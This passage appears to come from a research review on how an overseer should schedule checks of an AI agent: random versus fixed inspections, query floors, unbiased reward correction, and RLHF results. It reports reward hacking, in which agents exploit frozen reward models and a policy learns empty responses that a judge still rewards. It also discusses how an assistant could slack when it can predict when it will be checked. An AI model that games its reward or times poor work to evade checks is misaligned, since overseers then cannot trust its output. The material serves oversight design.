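Economists have studied this choice for inspections of firms. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator who pays for each inspection of a firm whose quality depends partly on effort that the regulator can't see. If the regulator mainly wants information, inspections at fixed intervals are best, because a random inspection may come soon after the last one, when there is little new to learn. If the regulator mainly wants to keep the firm working hard, inspections should be random and equally likely at every moment.

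When both matter, the best policy combines the two. After an inspection, the firm gets a fixed-length "holiday" from inspections. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest into a pool for random inspection.

The holiday depends on the model's assumption that a firm's quality persists, which means slacking during the holiday can still show up at the next inspection. At the law firm, a careless memo doesn't affect the quality of the next one, so an assistant that knew it had a holiday could safely write badly until it ended.

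In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle study a worker who loses the job if an inspection finds shirking. They find that predictable inspections are best when work mainly produces breakthroughs, and random ones are best when it mainly prevents breakdowns. An overseer who checks for hidden failures is closer to the second case.

Inspectors usually arrive unannounced at American nursing homes, but the timing is easy to guess. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that the homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches. Patient survival follows the same pattern. They estimate that making inspections unpredictable would raise effort as much as 10% more inspections would, with very little loss of information. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care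 Quality*, found that nearly all the improvements disappear as soon as an inspection is over. The ratings still predicted which homes were better, but probably overstated how good the homes were.

More frequent checks can make the problem worse if they follow a pattern. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports a field experiment with market vendors who illegally sold hake. Vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often when inspectors came frequently on a predictable schedule as under any other arrangement, because they learned the schedule from the frequent visits.

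The people who run nursing homes and fish stalls know what an inspector wants, but a learning agent might never pick up a pattern in its checks, particularly if nothing it observes reveals the date or the number of memos so far. If the overseer is sure it won't, fixed intervals have a lower total cost. Otherwise, random timing keeps the checked work representative of the rest, though it raises the total cost by about 41% in the example (the same gap as the 29% saving, measured from the lower figure).

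### What a low rate will miss

If a failure occurs in one episode in 1,000, the overseer needs about 3,000 random checks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since 0.999 to the power 3,000 is about 0.05. More generally, the number of checks she needs is about three divided by the failure rate. A lawyer who grades 40 memos a year would take 75 years to make 3,000 checks. At one query in 316 rounds, they would take nearly a million rounds.

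Changes that affect only some of the work also take longer to find. Suppose a new court ruling makes 10% of memos wrong, and the lawyer checks 1% of all memos at random. On average, one memo in 1,000 is both wrong and checked, so the lawyer finds the problem after an average of 1,000 memos, about 100 of which will have been wrong.

The best query rate is the same whether a fault affects every round or only some of them. A fault that affects a tenth of the rounds takes ten times as long to find, but it does a tenth as much damage per round on average. These effects cancel, so the overseer can use the square-root rule with L as the loss in each *affected* round. They don't cancel if the run ends before she finds the fault, or if even a single failure would be too harmful to accept.

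She can find problems sooner if she knows where they are likely. Suppose 10% of memos concern tax, and she has ten checks for every 1,000 memos. If she picks memos at random, a problem that affects every tax memo takes an average of 1,000 memos to show up in a check, while one that affects every non-tax memo takes 111. If she gives five checks to tax memos and five to the rest, both take about 200. Each tax memo then has a 5% chance of being graded and each of the others about 0.6%, so she has to allow for the difference when she uses the grades to estimate overall quality.

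### Correcting a reward model without bias

Random grades can also correct a reward model's scores during training. Suppose the model gives a memo the score m, and the lawyer would give it r. She grades the memo with probability e. The training procedure then records

- m, if she didn't grade it;
- m + (r − m)/e, if she did.

The correction is larger than the model's error because each graded memo also has to represent the ones she didn't grade. Averaged over the lottery, the recorded score is m + e × (r − m)/e, which equals r. The scores are therefore correct on average, or unbiased, however bad the reward model is.

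The model rates the padded tax memo at 9, and the lawyer would rate it at 2. If each such memo has a 4% chance of being graded, the procedure records 9 for the 96% that are not graded and 9 − 7/0.04, or −166, for the 4% that are. The average is 2, the same as the lawyer's rating, so the agent no longer gains on average from padding.

This remains true if the assistant can request extra grades. The procedure records r if the assistant requests one, and the expected score is still r if it doesn't. Before c is subtracted, the assistant therefore gains nothing by keeping bad work away from the lawyer.

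But the designer has to leave the extreme scores unchanged. If the procedure raised −166 to 0 to keep every score between 0 and 10, the padded memo would average 8.64, more than the 8 a careful memo earns, so the assistant would gain by padding again.

The disadvantage is noise. For a memo with a given error, the variance of the recorded score, the average squared distance from its mean, is

variance = (r − m)² × (1 − e)/e

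For the padded memo, the variance is 49 × 24 = 1,176, which gives a standard deviation of about 34 points on a ten-point scale. A learner would need many such memos before their average was useful. If the reward model is off by only 1 point, the standard deviation falls to 4.9. A better reward model therefore makes the correction less noisy, and the correction removes the model's remaining bias.

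The lawyer can use the same formula to estimate the average quality of 1,000 memos from about 40 random grades. If the model's typical error is 1 point, her estimate has a standard error of about 0.15 points. The grades have a standard deviation of 2 points, so a plain average of the 40 would have a standard error of about 0.3 points. If the model's typical error were more than 2 points, she would do better to ignore the model and use the plain average.

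The chance of a grade can differ from memo to memo, as long as the procedure divides by the right one. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, built a learning algorithm on this principle. For each new example, it does the following:

1. It calculates a probability p from the example and the labels it has seen so far.
2. It requests the label with probability p.
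3. If it gets the label, it stores the example with a weight of 1/p.
4. It picks the predictor with the smallest weighted error on the stored examples.

The lawyer weighted her tax and contract grades in the same way. This weighting makes the weighted error an unbiased estimate of the true error. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that the correction works because the algorithm sets the selection probabilities itself, so the sample's bias is known exactly. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) shows that the same weights give an unbiased average of any quantity that depends on an example and its label. The lawyer could therefore use one set of grades to estimate both the average grade and the share of memos with serious errors.

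Beygelzimer and colleagues also show that if the query probability p never falls below some floor p_min, the algorithm's error estimates converge to the true errors, whatever rule sets p above that floor. But a low floor weakens the guarantee. The algorithm may need up to 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning, or 1,250 times as many for a floor of 4%.

This limit is very pessimistic. According to the variance formula, cutting a constant rate from 4% to 2% roughly doubles the noise variance. Twice as many memos would restore the precision and require about the same number of grades.

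Beygelzimer and colleagues also found an algorithm that doesn't need a floor. It keeps the predictors that have done well so far and sets p according to how much they disagree about the new example. If they all agree, the label can't help to choose between them, so p can fall to zero. In their experiments, this approach and a simpler variant needed substantially fewer labels than learning from every example, and predicted no worse.

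The proof assumes that examples all come from the same distribution. If the right answer changes, the remaining predictors could all agree on the old one, and the algorithm would be as confidently wrong as the assistant was about merger files. A floor on how often the overseer asks guards against this.

### HYQUE, a minimum rate with added queries

Li and Li designed an algorithm called HYQUE for rewards that change by an unknown amount. It has a fixed budget of B queries for T rounds, and combines a guaranteed minimum rate with extra queries when spending falls behind schedule. Take a run of a million rounds with 100,000 queries, so that the agent can query one round in ten on average. HYQUE then works as follows:

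1. It divides time into blocks that double in length, here 20 rounds, then 40, 80, 160 and so on.
2. In each block, it runs several copies of a standard bandit algorithm. One copy covers the whole block, and shorter ones start at random. In a block of 160 rounds, a copy lasting 80 rounds starts at each of two points with a probability of 71%, and one lasting 20 rounds starts at each of eight points with a probability of 35%. Where copies overlap, the shortest one acts and the others wait.
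3. Each copy queries at the start of its life, for about one in 20 of the rounds in which it acts, and always at least once. It then stops querying and chooses options in the same proportions as before. If it chose an option in 20 of 50 query rounds, it keeps choosing that option 40% of the time.
4. After each query, HYQUE tests whether rewards have changed. One test looks for rewards higher than the agent thought possible, and the other for rewards well below its optimistic estimates. If either test detects a change, HYQUE starts again with the shortest block.
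5. In a round with no planned query, it compares the number of queries so far with an even pace. If it has fallen too far behind, it queries in that round as well.

The copies guarantee a minimum query rate of about half the budget spread over the run. By round 500,000, they would have used about 25,000 queries, compared with 50,000 at an even pace. To avoid long bursts, HYQUE lets the total fall up to about 3,200 queries behind the even pace at that point, and adds queries if it falls further behind.

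Each copy follows a small front-loaded schedule, but HYQUE adapts to change by starting new copies throughout the run, at several time scales. Short copies can detect sudden changes, while long ones collect enough rewards to compare nearly equal options. Li and Li prove that, with a large enough budget, HYQUE is unlikely to go more than T/√B rounds (about 3,200 here) without a query.

HYQUE is less of a compromise between agent and overseer than its design suggests. Li and Li call the extra queries "on-demand", but HYQUE adds them when query use falls behind schedule, regardless of how uncertain the agent is. An overseer could do the same by tracking the time elapsed and the queries used. Their proof uses only the minimum query rate to limit regret, and shows only that the extra queries don't worsen that limit by more than a constant factor. It therefore supports steady querying, but doesn't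 show whether an agent can choose its extra queries well.

### What a smaller budget costs

Li and Li measure change by V, the total variation. In each round they take the largest change in any option's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and they add these up over the run. Twenty sudden changes of 0.5 each would give V = 10. With K options, HYQUE's regret grows no faster than

K^(1/3) × V^(1/3) × T / B^(1/3)

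up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can achieve a better rate in the worst case. For fixed rewards, the corresponding rate from Efroni and colleagues is

K^(1/2) × T / B^(1/2)

Both count only lost reward, since the budget already limits the queries. This table applies them to a million rounds with two options and V = 10, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Query budget | Regret with fixed rewards | Regret with changing rewards |
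|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4,500 | 58,500 |
| 50,000 | 6,300 | 73,700 |
| Increase from halving the budget | 41% | 26% |

Halving the query budget increases regret by a smaller percentage when rewards change than when they are fixed, but only because regret is already much higher. In points, the increase is about eight times as large. To halve regret, the overseer needs four times as many queries when rewards are fixed and eight times as many when they change.

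The proof that no algorithm can do better shows why. Li and Li divide the run into batches and make one option slightly better than the rest in each batch, so an agent has to find the best option again in every batch. An agent that uses many queries in one batch has too few left for the others, but if it uses only a few in each, it can't tell the options apart.

When the overseer knows V in advance, a much simpler schedule achieves the same rate. Li and Li divide the run into equal batches and query only at the start of each. In the example, each batch would last about 5,200 rounds and begin with about 520 queries. An overseer could set this schedule before the run began, without relying on the agent to judge when to ask.

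If rewards turn out not to change, a front-loaded schedule would do at least as well as spreading queries out. Efroni and colleagues give a limit on regret for a budget that grows steadily, which is about twice the rate for a budget available from the start. In the example, that raises a fairly small regret of about 4,500 points to about 8,900. If rewards do change, an agent that has used its whole budget in the first 100,000 rounds has to act on old information for the other 900,000.

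### Whether HYQUE would work in practice

Li and Li report no experiments, and their guarantee holds only if the number of queries grows faster than T^(3/4), which is about 32,000 for a million rounds. The square-root rule would use only about 3,200. For 1,000 memos, T^(3/4) is about 178, far more than the law firm's 40 grades. The condition describes growth rather than an exact minimum, but it suggests that the theory doesn't extend to an overseer who checks very rarely.

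HYQUE's tests for change are a more serious problem. Li and Li took them from MASTER, an earlier algorithm that sees the reward in every round. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) proves that MASTER's tests can't detect any change, however large, in a run of fewer than 1.24 billion rounds. The minimum is 143 billion rounds with the settings proposed for a two-option bandit.

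The tests fail because their thresholds are too high. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the average gap between what the agent expects and what it receives can't be more than 1. In a run of a million rounds, even the more sensitive of the two tests requires a gap of more than 5. HYQUE multiplies its margins of error by the same factors as MASTER and uses only the queried rewards, so its tests should need even longer runs.

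Without working tests, MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random times. The upper limit on its regret is also uninformative for any run shorter than about 400 trillion rounds, because it is higher than the regret of an agent that gets everything wrong. HYQUE would still start new copies and make its minimum number of queries, so it could respond to some changes. But it would not detect a change and restart in response, which it is designed to do.

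Gerogiannis and colleagues also simulated bandits whose rewards changed suddenly. Methods based on quickest change detection, a branch of statistics for noticing changes soon after they happen, consistently did better than MASTER and random restarts. An overseer could combine one of these methods with a query floor, but detection would take longer than in the simulations, where the agent saw every reward. A method that needs 50 rewards to detect a change would take about 1,000 rounds at a floor of one query in 20 rounds.

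## What training from human feedback shows about stopping and selecting queries

A query floor guards against changes in the world, such as a new court ruling. But training can make old grades less useful even if the world stays the same. As an assistant learns to score well with a reward model, it starts writing memos unlike the ones the lawyer graded to train that model, and the model's scores for them may be badly wrong.

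Suppose the lawyer grades 1,000 of the assistant's early memos, which are three to eight pages long. She gives the longer ones higher grades because they cover more of the case law, so the reward model learns to prefer length. Training then pushes the assistant to write 30-page memos. The reward model predicts excellent grades for them, but the lawyer would grade them poorly because no client would read that much. Her 1,000 grades are still correct, but none is for a 30-page memo.

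The agent's own learning causes the distribution shift, as in the Road Runner experiment. This leads to over-optimisation, where the predicted reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

A milder version happens even with familiar memos. In an invented example, the assistant drafts 100 versions of a memo. Their true grades and the reward model's errors are independent and follow bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The version with the highest predicted grade is truly about 1.8 points better than average, but the model overrates it by another 1.8 points, even though its errors average zero across all the versions.

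A front-loaded schedule can't correct these errors, because the lawyer stops grading before the assistant writes the memos that would reveal them. But she knows when training is changing the assistant, so she can time her queries to those changes.

### Labels throughout training

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without showing them a score. Instead, people watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one in which better things happened. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the agent learned from the model's scores. If the model gives two clips scores of r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

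1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

A 1-point lead gives 73%, and a 3-point lead gives 95%. Each comparison is a query, and the person's answer is a label.

In the robotics tasks, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, using 700 labels per task. In Atari, results with 5,500 labels varied by game. The labels covered less than 1% of the agents' experience.

For Atari, Christiano and colleagues first collected 500 labels from an untrained agent, then reduced the labelling rate roughly in inverse proportion to training time. The early labels provided a usable reward model, and the later ones corrected it as the agent reached new situations. They trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels to give new ones enough weight.

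They then tested collecting all the labels at the beginning. The agents did poorly, and some behaved bizarrely. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. The labels in these tests came from a program that compared clips by the game's true reward, so a change in human judgement can't explain the poor results. The Atari runs with only early labels had 5,000 labels instead of 5,500, which seems too small a difference to explain the failure.

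Christiano and colleagues also tested selecting the clips at random. Their usual method trained three reward models and chose the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most, but random selection did better in some tasks. They call the disagreement method a crude approximation and say that the ideal would be to select queries by their expected value of information, citing Krueger and colleagues.

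### New agents trained on old reward models

In a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used a similar schedule in nine games. Their agents first imitated recordings of an expert player, then trained for 50 million steps. The full schedule had 500 initial labels and 6,300 later ones. Its formula implies that the rate fell from about 53 labels per 100,000 steps at the start to about five at the end, and that roughly a quarter of the later labels came in the second half of training.

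Ibarz and colleagues chose clips at random. They had tried selecting clips by disagreement between reward models, but this worked no better than random selection and slowed down training.

To test what happens when labelling stops, researchers froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents against them from scratch. The new agents did much worse than the originals in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and did not do significantly better in any game, even though the reward models had already learned from a full run of labels, which should have made the task easier. With continuing labels and some extra ones generated from the expert's recordings, agents had scored about 35,000, 3,000 and 52,000 in these three games.

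In the failed runs, new agents found loopholes in the frozen reward models, so the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score plummeted. When annotators kept labelling, they could mark such behaviour as bad once it became common. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the reward model, though performance sometimes dropped temporarily with continued labelling too.

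The frozen models' labels covered an entire earlier run, so the models had more information than a front-loaded schedule would provide. But those labels had corrected the first agent's mistakes, and a new agent could make different ones.

Most of these runs also used labels calculated from the true game score. When people supplied the labels, continued querying did not correct their misjudgements. In Pong and Breakout, they rewarded hitting the ball more than scoring, so the agent sometimes gained reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, although the game doesn't, and the agent became passive.

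### One batch of labels or several

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that most existing implementations collect preferences once, from a language model that isn't changing, and train the reward model on that fixed set.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared this with four rounds of labelling. In each round, they collected preferences between the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and optimised the policy against it. The policy had 410 million parameters. A separate model with 7 billion parameters, the gold model, supplied all the labels in place of human judges.

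The measure of how far training had moved the policy was its KL divergence from the original policy. This compares the probabilities that the two policies give to the trained policy's responses. In a response of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), a KL of 200 means that each token is, on average, about 2.2 times as likely under the trained policy as under the original.

With one round of labels, the gold model's average score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high KL divergence if each round restarted from the original policy. Training the reward model on the labels from all four rounds gave the best results.

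Part of this improvement came from having more labels. But a reward model trained only on the last 1,000 labels also avoided the collapse, so it mattered which responses the labels covered. Wolf and colleagues did not test a reward model trained on 4,000 labels from the original policy, so their experiment doesn't compare early and repeated labelling using the same number of labels.

The gains flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. When each round continued from the previous policy instead of restarting, the average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds. New labels can therefore improve a reward model without fixing a policy that has already learned to exploit it. An overseer who finds this exploitation late may need to return to an earlier version of the policy.

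In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested a larger model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. Their baseline collected all its labels on responses from the original model. Their new method updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the baseline's performance with 200,000. They also project that a million labels with the new method would match a billion with the baseline, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

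The tenfold saving comes from several changes together. Besides using fresh labels, the new method modelled its uncertainty about rewards and used this to choose which responses to compare. Earlier methods that used fresh labels collapsed after a while, which Asghari and colleagues prevented by adding a small positive number to every training signal. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels and judged the results, so the saving might differ with human judges.

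*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that most studies favour repeated rounds over a single batch, but finds that explicit reward modelling also explains a substantial part of the gap between them.

Some "online" training methods generate new responses throughout training but score them with a fixed reward model, without checking the true reward again. These scores don't count as queries toward a query floor. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that fully online training of this kind is vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the model exploits faults in the reward.

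Some researchers instead try to make better use of old labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) corrects for the shift without new samples or labels, and *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the policy's latest responses during training. These methods may reduce the number of queries needed. But if the lawyer has never graded a very long memo, adjusting her old grades cannot establish how much she would dislike one.

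### Random and active selection of comparisons

An overseer who decides to keep collecting labels must then choose which outputs to compare. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares random and active selection in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The paper uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to a fixed reference model.

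The models generated new responses throughout training, and another model, the judge, labelled selected pairs. Each run used 10,000 examples, and Oh and colleagues repeated most settings with three random seeds. The active method had two steps:

1. It selected the prompts for which the policy's responses had the highest entropy, meaning that the policy gave its own responses low probability.
2. Among those prompts, it selected the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, a score based on how much more likely each response had become than under the reference model.

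The table shows how often a judge from the GPT-5 family preferred the trained model's response to the original model's. The same judge supplied the training labels.

| Task | Policy | Judge | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
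| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

Random selection had a higher average than active selection in all six cases, and in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, policy and judge that Oh and colleagues tested. Many of the other differences were small compared with the variation between seeds. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection adds little because the current policy's responses are already informative and modern models need only light steering.

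Active selection protected some runs from losing general ability, but not in every setting. When Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness with a safety-focused judge called Beaver, its average score on standard ability tests fell by 9.6 points with random selection but hardly changed with active selection. The fall varied greatly between seeds, which suggests that a few runs collapsed. With Llama-3.2-3B and a weak judge, the average score fell by 9.4 points with active selection but rose slightly with random selection.

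Active selection also increased the time for each cycle of querying and updating from nine seconds to 181. The added time matters when a model can supply the labels cheaply. At the law firm, three minutes of computing would be worthwhile if they saved even a small part of the senior lawyer's hour.

The active rule that Oh and colleagues tested may also have been a poor one, because it prefers pairs with the largest reward differences. If a reward model correctly predicts with 95% confidence which memo the lawyer will prefer, her answer will usually teach it little. Comparing near-identical memos doesn't help much either. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) recommend pairs with moderate reward differences that also cover a wide variety of responses. Their method estimates how much each comparison would teach the last layer of the reward model, and they report that it did better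 than other selection methods across several models and datasets. The failure of the rule Oh and colleagues tested therefore doesn't show that every active method would fail.

Other work also favours active selection. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, matched responses in a Swiss-style tournament, with pairings designed to be informative. This did significantly better than the other methods they tested when labels were scarce. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), a model that scores individual reasoning steps learned more from 256,000 examples chosen actively than from the same number chosen at random from a pool of over a million.

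These results don't necessarily contradict those of Oh and colleagues. A process reward model may improve on its own benchmark but do little to improve a policy trained against it, and choosing from a fixed pool differs from choosing among a policy's latest responses.

### Sending only some comparisons to people

Most developers can't afford to send every comparison to a person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the 2026 cost of a human preference label at about $1 or more, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, compared with less than one cent for an AI label. It describes AI labels as low in noise but high in bias, so collecting more of them won't necessarily correct their errors.

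Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used a reward model to decide which comparisons people should see. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model labels the whole dataset.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and scores both responses in each pair.
3. The method ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with the language model's label.
4. It keeps labels with strong agreement, reverses those with very strong disagreement, and sends some of the doubtful ones to people.
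5. The reward model trains again on the corrected data, and the process repeats.

Xu and colleagues report that their method matched the quality of full human labelling on two datasets while people labelled only 6–7% of the pairs. Models trained on the resulting data outperformed those trained on fully human-labelled data.

This approach has the same weakness as the assistant that was confident about merger files. If the language model consistently favours padded memos, the reward model will learn to favour them too. The two will agree, so the padded memos will rarely reach a person.

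As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample of fewer than 0.1% of the pairs before relying on the confident labels. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that is fewer than 100 checks. These would probably reveal a serious misunderstanding of the task. But if the language model were wrong about 3% of the confident pairs, people would disagree with only about three labels in the sample, which could easily look like ordinary differences of opinion.

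Adding random human labels might be fairly cheap. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons to label, at $1 per human label and one cent per AI label. Sending 7% to people and the rest to the AI would cost about $800, and sending another 2% to people at random would add about $200. But if each human label took an hour of the senior lawyer's time, those 200 extra labels would take five working weeks.

It is less clear how well such savings carry over to a trained policy. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes HyPER, another method for dividing comparisons between people and models. HyPER was tested on reward models and on selecting the best of several responses, but not on policy training. The paper proposes its own way to allocate human labels, then trains a policy on these labels and on AI labels for the remaining comparisons.

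### Who selects the queries

In most of these experiments, a reward model or a rule selects which outputs to label, although the policy often influences which outputs are available. None of the experiments trains a policy to decide when to request a label.

| Study | What selects the comparisons | What the policy contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Disagreement among reward models | Clips of its behaviour |
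| Ibarz and colleagues | A random draw | Clips of its behaviour |
| Wolf and colleagues | A fixed round of labelling | Responses |
| Asghari and colleagues | A preset order for prompts, and the reward model's uncertainty for responses | Candidate responses |
| Oh and colleagues | A formula applied to the policy's probabilities | Candidate responses and its own confidence |
| Xu and colleagues | A reward model's agreement with existing labels | Nothing, because the dataset is fixed |

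These results therefore can't show whether a policy would choose its queries well, or learn to avoid them when it expected a low reward. The active rule in Oh and colleagues' experiment comes closest to letting the policy choose, because it depends on the policy's confidence. It would rarely select a prompt that the policy answered badly but with near certainty.

### Using random expert labels to detect over-optimisation

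The evidence supports continuing to query during training more strongly than it supports any particular rate. The Atari experiments and Wolf and colleagues both found that labelling later behaviour can prevent severe over-optimisation. But the Atari experiments kept reducing the labelling rate, and Wolf and colleagues labelled in rounds. Neither tested a small, constant share of random expert labels.

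Oh and colleagues' results suggest that randomly chosen labels can be almost as useful for training as actively chosen ones. However, they compared all-random with all-active selection, whereas a query floor would combine the two. They also used AI judges throughout, and some kept rating a policy favorably after it had stopped working.

In one example, Gemma-2B was trained with Beaver as its judge. Its average response length fell from 206 characters to zero, yet its win rate rose from 50% to over 70%.

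| Training step | Empty responses in a sample of 16 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 |
| 200 | 10 |
| 300 | 15 |
| 500 and later | 16 |

Beaver was judging the policy's current responses, so fresh labels alone didn't solve the problem. Someone with better judgement had to look at them.

A small minimum rate of random checks would probably have caught this failure quickly. The training settings imply about 1,600 new comparisons every 100 steps. If a person had read one response from a random 2% of these, she would have read 32. About 6% of responses were empty at step 100, and at that rate the chance of finding at least one empty response among the 32 would have been 86%. (This calculation is not part of the study.) She could then have stopped the run and gone back to an earlier version of the policy before most of its responses were empty. Checking 32 responses would probably have missed a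 much rarer failure.

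## Whether a language model knows when it needs checking and when it is being checked

If the senior lawyer lets her assistant choose which memos she grades, she relies on it to know which ones are likely to be poor, whereas picking them at random relies on the assistant not knowing which ones she will pick. Recent experiments have measured how well language models make similar judgments, but none let a model decide when to see its own reward.

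### How well models predict their own mistakes

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. If 90% of the assistant's memos are good and it reports 90% confidence in every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help an overseer choose which memos to check. For that, the assistant also has to be less confident about its poor memos than about its good ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

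On short questions, the best models do about as well as a person at judging how likely their answers are to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions could be answered only by someone who had been present, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The models were graded by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81. Guessing among four options and always reporting 25% would average 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and the one person who took the test scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing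 would.

Longer tasks are much harder to judge. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 100 real software problems. A second copy of the same model then reviewed each finished patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. In another condition, the copy made its estimate before any work began.

| Model | Average estimate after review | Actual success | AUROC after review | AUROC before the work |
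|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Seeing the patch didn't help and may have made the estimates slightly less informative, although the differences were too small to be sure. 72% of the failures would have gone unchecked if a person had stepped in only when the reviewer's estimate fell below 70%. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the unchecked share to 45%.

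An overseer can correct a model's general overconfidence by lowering all its estimates. A simple adjustment of this kind almost eliminated GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error. But it leaves the patches ranked in the same order, so it doesn't help her decide which to check.

Even a weak ordering helps the lawyer find poor memos, though. Suppose 100 of the law firm's 1,000 memos are poor and she has time to grade 40. If she picks at random, she finds four poor ones on average. If she instead grades the 40 with the lowest confidence scores, and the assistant's scores for good and poor memos follow bell curves of equal width, she finds about seven at an AUROC of 0.58 and about nine at 0.64. In both cases, more than 90 poor memos still go out ungraded. This arithmetic is illustrative and would not fit Gemini 3 Pro, which put nearly all its estimates close to 100%.

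Other results are similar or worse. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model they tested was overconfident, though most predicted their successes better than chance. Several became more overconfident as they worked through a task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a narrow case study of six frontier models, found that for five of them, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong.

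That paper also cites research finding that models trained to imitate examples tend towards calibrated confidence, while training that optimises a reward pushes them towards overconfidence. If so, training an assistant on the lawyer's grades could also damage the estimates it needs to choose its own queries.

### Asking for help at a stated cost

A model could estimate its own uncertainty well and still not act on it sensibly. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B declined to answer more often when it was less confident, but it generally answered unless its confidence was below about 39%.

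You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, tested whether models ask when asking pays. Seven open models answered 2,291 multiple-choice questions, earning 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On any question, a model could instead use the answer of an expert whose accuracy and cost it knew. To get the highest expected score, it should do this only if

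its own confidence < the expert's accuracy − the cost

If the expert is right 80% of the time and asking deducts 0.1 points, the model should ask when its confidence is below 70%. If asking deducts 1.5 points, the model should never ask, because even a correct expert answer would leave it with −0.5 points, while its own answer can't score below 0.

All seven models kept asking at that cost, in 21% to 94% of trials. They asked more often when they were less confident, but the value of the expert's answer had little effect on how often they asked. When asking was free, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by at least 42 percentage points in every model. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6. Four of the models asked considerably more often once asking had a small cost.

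The main experiment used fairly small models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so it may understate what a model can do when it does the calculation first. But You and colleagues also compared 46 models, including GPT-6 Sol, under varying response formats. Even after allowing for sampling error, 28 of them asked in more than 5% of trials at the highest cost, and 16 asked in more than half.

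Barkan and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about how models decide. Their models chose whether to take on risky tasks roughly rationally, given their own over-optimistic estimates, so better estimates would be enough to fix those decisions. But they wouldn't fix the decisions of the models that gave up 1.5 points for an answer worth at most 1, because a model can avoid that loss without estimating anything.

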